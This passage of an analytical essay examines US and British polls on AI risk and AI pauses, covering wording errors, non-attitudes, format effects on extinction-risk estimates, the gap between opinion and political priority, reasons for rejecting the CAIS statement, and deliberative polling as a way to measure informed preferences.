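AIPI, by contrast, launched itself by releasing the results of its first poll on 11 August 2023, three weeks after the fieldwork. In the announcement, which the Benton Institute (2023) carried, AIPI warned policymakers to legislate if they did not want to be "behind the curve or out of touch with Americans". The Hill covered the poll, as did the technology news site DailyAI in *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the results seemed to show elite and popular opinion diverging.

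DailyAI did not mention that AIPI favours caution. It reported that 76% of voters saw AI as a potential threat to human existence, but that figure includes the 33% who were only "somewhat" concerned. It also left out that 49% supported a legally enforced pause, the poll's weakest result for advocates of one.

It also repeated an error from AIPI's announcement, which seems to have taken one number from each of two similar questions AIPI had asked about the pace of AI.

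| Where the figures appear | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, "go slowly and deliberately" or "speed up" | 82% | 8% |
| AI Impacts, "slow down" or "more quickly develop" | 72% | 12% |
| AIPI's announcement, via the Benton Institute | 72% | 8% |
| DailyAI | 72% | 8% |
| PauseAI | 72% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, current website | 82% | 8% |

The mistake makes the result only four points more favorable to AIPI, but it spread because nobody who copied it checked the questionnaire. PauseAI also credits the result to YouGov, which did the fieldwork, and so obscures who sponsored the poll. The two figures now paired on AIPI's website do belong together, but AIPI says the 82% "prefer slowing down" AI, when they had agreed to going "slowly and deliberately". Someone content with the current pace could have chosen that.

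By 2026, pollsters were asking about actual bills. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. About a week later, Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans were in favour.

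Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned the day before, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, and Common Dreams covered his resignation and the poll together. It presented the poll as proof of appeal across the political spectrum, described Data for Progress only as a polling firm, and did not print the question.

The proposal combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% can't show how many voters want either one alone. It also can't show whether they would have preferred a milder policy, such as the mandatory safety standards that voters in AIPI's June poll chose over a temporary ban.

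## What the polls can show about informed preferences

Campaigners who cite the 51% support for a pause or the 59% support for the CAIS statement treat those figures as a measure of what Americans want. The figures would carry more weight if they matched people's informed preferences, meaning what people would want after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments on each side. Rethink Priorities' respondents had little chance to do either in a five-minute survey.

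### Opinions made up on the spot

When YouGov's first poll appeared on the EA Forum in April 2023, one commenter warned readers not to make much of it. The commenter argued that people will answer questions about things they know nothing about, but that such answers are easily swayed and don't affect how people vote or which leaders they trust. Another commenter made a comparison with climate change, noting that over half of young people in one survey had said humanity was doomed, yet support for Europe's green parties had not surged.

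Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s. Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, people changed sides so haphazardly that Converse thought only a minority held a real opinion and the rest answered as if at random. He called their answers "non-attitudes". John Zaller offered a more charitable explanation in 1992. He argued that most people hold considerations both for and against a policy and answer with whichever come to mind, so the wording of a question or recent news can change the result. Rethink Priorities has itself warned of "pseudo-opinions".

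Most people seem to know little about AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found limited knowledge of it among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They also found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. Dreksler and colleagues note that many pollsters assume respondents are familiar with AI and never measure whether they are.

Guesswork can also produce stable poll results. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, but Converse's totals were fairly stable too. If a thousand people toss a coin twice, about 500 get heads each time, although about half of the thousand get a different result the second time. To tell opinions from guesses, a pollster has to ask the same people again. Rethink Priorities drew a new sample for its June 2023 poll and excluded past participants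 from a further study that August. This stopped earlier questions from influencing later answers, but it also means nobody knows how many of the 51% would have said the same a month later.

A better reply is that random answers push a result towards an even split. Among respondents who took a side on the pause, 67% were in favour. If half of them had answered at random, the other half must have favoured a pause by 84% to 16%. Guesswork would therefore hide a majority more easily than create one. Zaller's version of the problem is harder to dismiss, because if everyone has seen the same week of alarming headlines, they will all err in the same direction.

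On the Forum, defenders of the polls said that most people have no settled view on most issues, so the polls could not have missed a truer belief. They also thought the answers showed how the public might react if AI became prominent. That is plausible for the public's first reaction, but Zaller's work suggests that opinion can split along party lines once politicians take opposing sides. A couple of Forum readers were already joking about such a split in 2023. In March 2026, Boffa and colleagues wrote that AI was still not a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

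A commenter from Rethink Priorities added that good methods exist for polling on obscure issues and that YouGov had not used them well. The two-sided pause question and the separate questions about worry and likelihood were improvements of this kind. They reduce bias in the answers, but they can't create informed opinions among respondents who have none.

### A median of 1% or 15%

The public's estimates of extinction risk can vary widely with the format of the question. Rethink Priorities let people give any percentage and got a median of 15%, while Public First offered six options and got a median of 1%. Low answers were also more common in Public First's poll, where at least half of respondents must have chosen 1% or less. David Moss of Rethink Priorities told a Forum reader that only around 30% of its respondents had answered from 0 to 4%.

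Respondents infer from a list of options what the pollster considers a normal answer. In a German experiment from the 1980s, researchers asked people how much television they watched each day. 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours when most of the options were below that, compared with 38% when most were above it. On open questions, people tend to favor round numbers, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. So Public First's format could have lowered estimates while Rethink Priorities' raised them.

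AI Impacts argues that true attitudes, "insofar as they exist", must be much lower than 15%, because people see several other risks as bigger. The premise is well supported. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which let people name three causes, pandemics (37%) also came far ahead of AI, which was about level with natural disasters (10%).

But AI Impacts' argument works only if few people think human extinction this century is roughly as likely as not. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 15% and thinks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are each at least as dangerous must think this. If only one of the four can cause extinction, the chances add up to at least 4 × 15 = 60%. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is at least 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%.

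Probably few do, at least in the sense of planning their lives around it. But people may not make their answers add up. When asked about one danger at a time, they often give figures that total more than 100%. Someone could say 15% for AI, 30% for nuclear war and 25% for climate change without considering the sum, and AI would still rank below the others. The rankings therefore show that people fear AI less than other threats, but not what probability anyone would give for AI.

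Rethink Priorities' own verbal question is better evidence for AI Impacts' view. In April 2023, only 22% thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely, yet two months later half put the risk by 2100 at 15% or more. The second period is longer, but not by enough to explain much of the gap. The two results could still be consistent if many people consider 15% less than "moderately likely". Fifteen per cent is probably too high, but saying it "must" be is too strong, and nothing shows that 1% is right. A pollster who repeats either question unchanged could still learn whether fear is growing.

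### Likely, but not a priority

The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The share who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two was 25%.

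That leaves only about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who thought AI would probably end humanity made it a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. This belief seems to have had almost no effect on people's political priorities. Perhaps many of the 27% didn't really believe it, or they believed it but thought the danger was distant or that no government could stop it. We can't tell from the published results which of these explanations is right.

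Saying that voters "don't care" about AI risk is an overstatement, because they could choose only two issues and may have picked, say, prices and healthcare. In Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey, people rated AI risk as important but rated most other causes higher. Still, a politician deciding where to spend time has reason to look at the 6% figure before the 27% figure.

The Argument's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, expects that could change quickly. He notes that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The magazine also found that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, where AI is already most present. It explains this by arguing that the danger remains theoretical until people see it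 in their own lives. In November 2026, Wiblin judged in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities wanted AI developed more carefully but that it wasn't yet "extremely important to them".

Polls usually measure this gap between opinion and action badly, because they seldom ask respondents to do anything. Dreksler and colleagues examined 189 opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe and only 7% were about behaviour. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought funding to study behaviour. Its Manifund appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed to test which harms from AI would lead people to sign a petition or join a campaign.

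In March 2026 the Lab published a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms. The Lab scored each harm by how willing people were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur on the discussion site LessWrong, reports the results.

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
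| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to be relative, with the most effective harm set at 100, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the Lab only assigned people a harm to read about, not a mood, so angry people may already have been readier to act.

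In a separate message test with 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that extinction was the least mobilising subject, while jobs and children did best. The two studies do not establish which subject would be the best alternative to extinction.

The LessWrong post describes the same pattern in real life. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. The experiment is stronger evidence, although it was British and the post reports no known equivalent in the United States. It also measures how well a short text prompts action, rather than people's considered judgment of how serious a danger is.

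### What people reject when they reject the CAIS statement

In an August 2023 follow-up study, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans recruited on Prolific whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and had them write briefly why. Of these, 342 disagreed. Researcher Lance Bush sorted their comments into themes, and Moss reviewed and recoded them. A comment could fall under several themes, but the coders counted only what it explicitly said. For example, they would not count "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

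| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

These are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement. One Forum reader was surprised that "only 23%" disbelieved in extinction from AI, and Moss explained that the figure didn't describe the whole public. The 23% amounts to about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample. Others may have held this view without writing it down, and some people who agreed with the statement may have held it too.

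The researchers didn't weight the results to match the population, and half of those who disagreed were about 30 or younger. Younger people mentioned other priorities more often than older people and were less likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (19% compared with 28%). If four fifths of those who disagree nationally are in the older group, roughly as among American adults in general, the share citing other priorities falls to about 31% and the share denying that AI would cause extinction rises to about 27%. Much of the lead of "other priorities" may therefore be due to the age of the sample. However, Rethink Priorities treated the age differences as exploratory, and people may have come up with their stated reasons after choosing an answer.

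Many respondents who named other priorities objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities infers that such people might still support action on AI, and some respondents who denied that AI could cause extinction wanted it monitored or used carefully. So the 26% who rejected the statement in June did not all oppose regulation.

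The same goes for the 59% who agreed. Rethink Priorities points out that "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same class of problem, or just that it deserves a place on the list. Someone who holds the last view has agreed to very little. The coders didn't analyse the comments of people who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky, so the study can't show how many of the 59% held each view. This ambiguity helps explain why AIPI's voters backed the statement by a much wider margin than they backed a pause.

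### Measuring informed preferences more directly

The easiest improvement is to give respondents arguments on both sides, but the result then depends on who writes them. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 56% agreed with Data for Progress's message in favour of slowing AI and 35% with its message against, a margin of 21 points. AIPI also supplied short arguments and found a margin of 74 points for going "slowly and deliberately". In YouGov's split sample, adding a sentence of critics' counter-argument barely changed support for a pause, which suggests that one sentence may also be too little to inform anyone.

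Pollsters can instead tell people what they would give up under a policy. In October 2025, according to the LessWrong post, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. That trade-off is real but easy to accept, since few people know what they would lose. A more specific question would mention delays to medical treatments, or Chinese companies catching up. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, similarly argued that support for a basic income for people who lose work to AI doesn't mean much until someone says whether the payment is $15,000 or $50,000.

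For its *UK AI Compass Report*, Diffusion put several trade-offs to 2,911 British adults in June 2026. On the four with the clearest results, people chose regulation by between three to one and seven to one. They were almost evenly split on digital identity and on sharing health service data, which suggests that they were weighing the options rather than always choosing caution. Diffusion calls the support for regulation a "settled consensus". King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, however, calls British opinion "highly unsettled", because a quarter to a third of people neither agreed nor disagreed with statements about AI, such as that it is positive for humanity. These descriptions could both be right, since people who are unsure whether AI will turn out well can still be sure that somebody should be checking it.

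A more demanding method is to inform some people and compare their views with those of people who weren't informed. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. Some took orders from a human manager and others from an algorithm. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, whereas factual information shifted those views significantly. If that holds for other questions about AI, using chatbots more may not make the public's preferences much more informed, and people's current poll answers could change as they learn more.

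Better-informed people would not necessarily be more complacent about AI. The LessWrong post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. However, the experiments tested the effect of reading one side's story, which isn't the same as being informed.

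A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, comes closest to measuring an informed preference. The organisers survey a random sample, give the participants briefing materials that advocates on each side have checked, and bring them together for a day or more. Participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the original survey again. Ideally, a control group that did not deliberate also answers it again, so that the organisers can compare the two groups to see what the deliberation changed.

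Such an event on AI could use Rethink Priorities' pause question word for word. With 500 participants, the margin of error would be about 4 points, small enough to detect a change from 51% support to 65% or 35%. Organisers would find it hard to prepare the briefing, because experts disagree about the size of the risk and about whether a pause would reduce it. The result would also be a poor forecast of elections, since most voters won't spend a weekend studying the subject.

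Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on generative AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It covered how chatbots should behave, so it can't show what the participants would have thought of a pause. No known deliberative poll from 2024 to 2026 covered a pause, a federal regulator or extinction risk. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) proposes informed public deliberation on AI, including across borders, but doesn't measure whether opinions change.

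As a smaller, inexpensive step, Rethink Priorities could invite back the Prolific users who took its earlier AI surveys, whom it can identify because it has excluded them from later ones. It could give half of them a balanced briefing and ask everyone the pause question again. It would then learn how many people had kept their original answer and which way the briefing had moved the rest.
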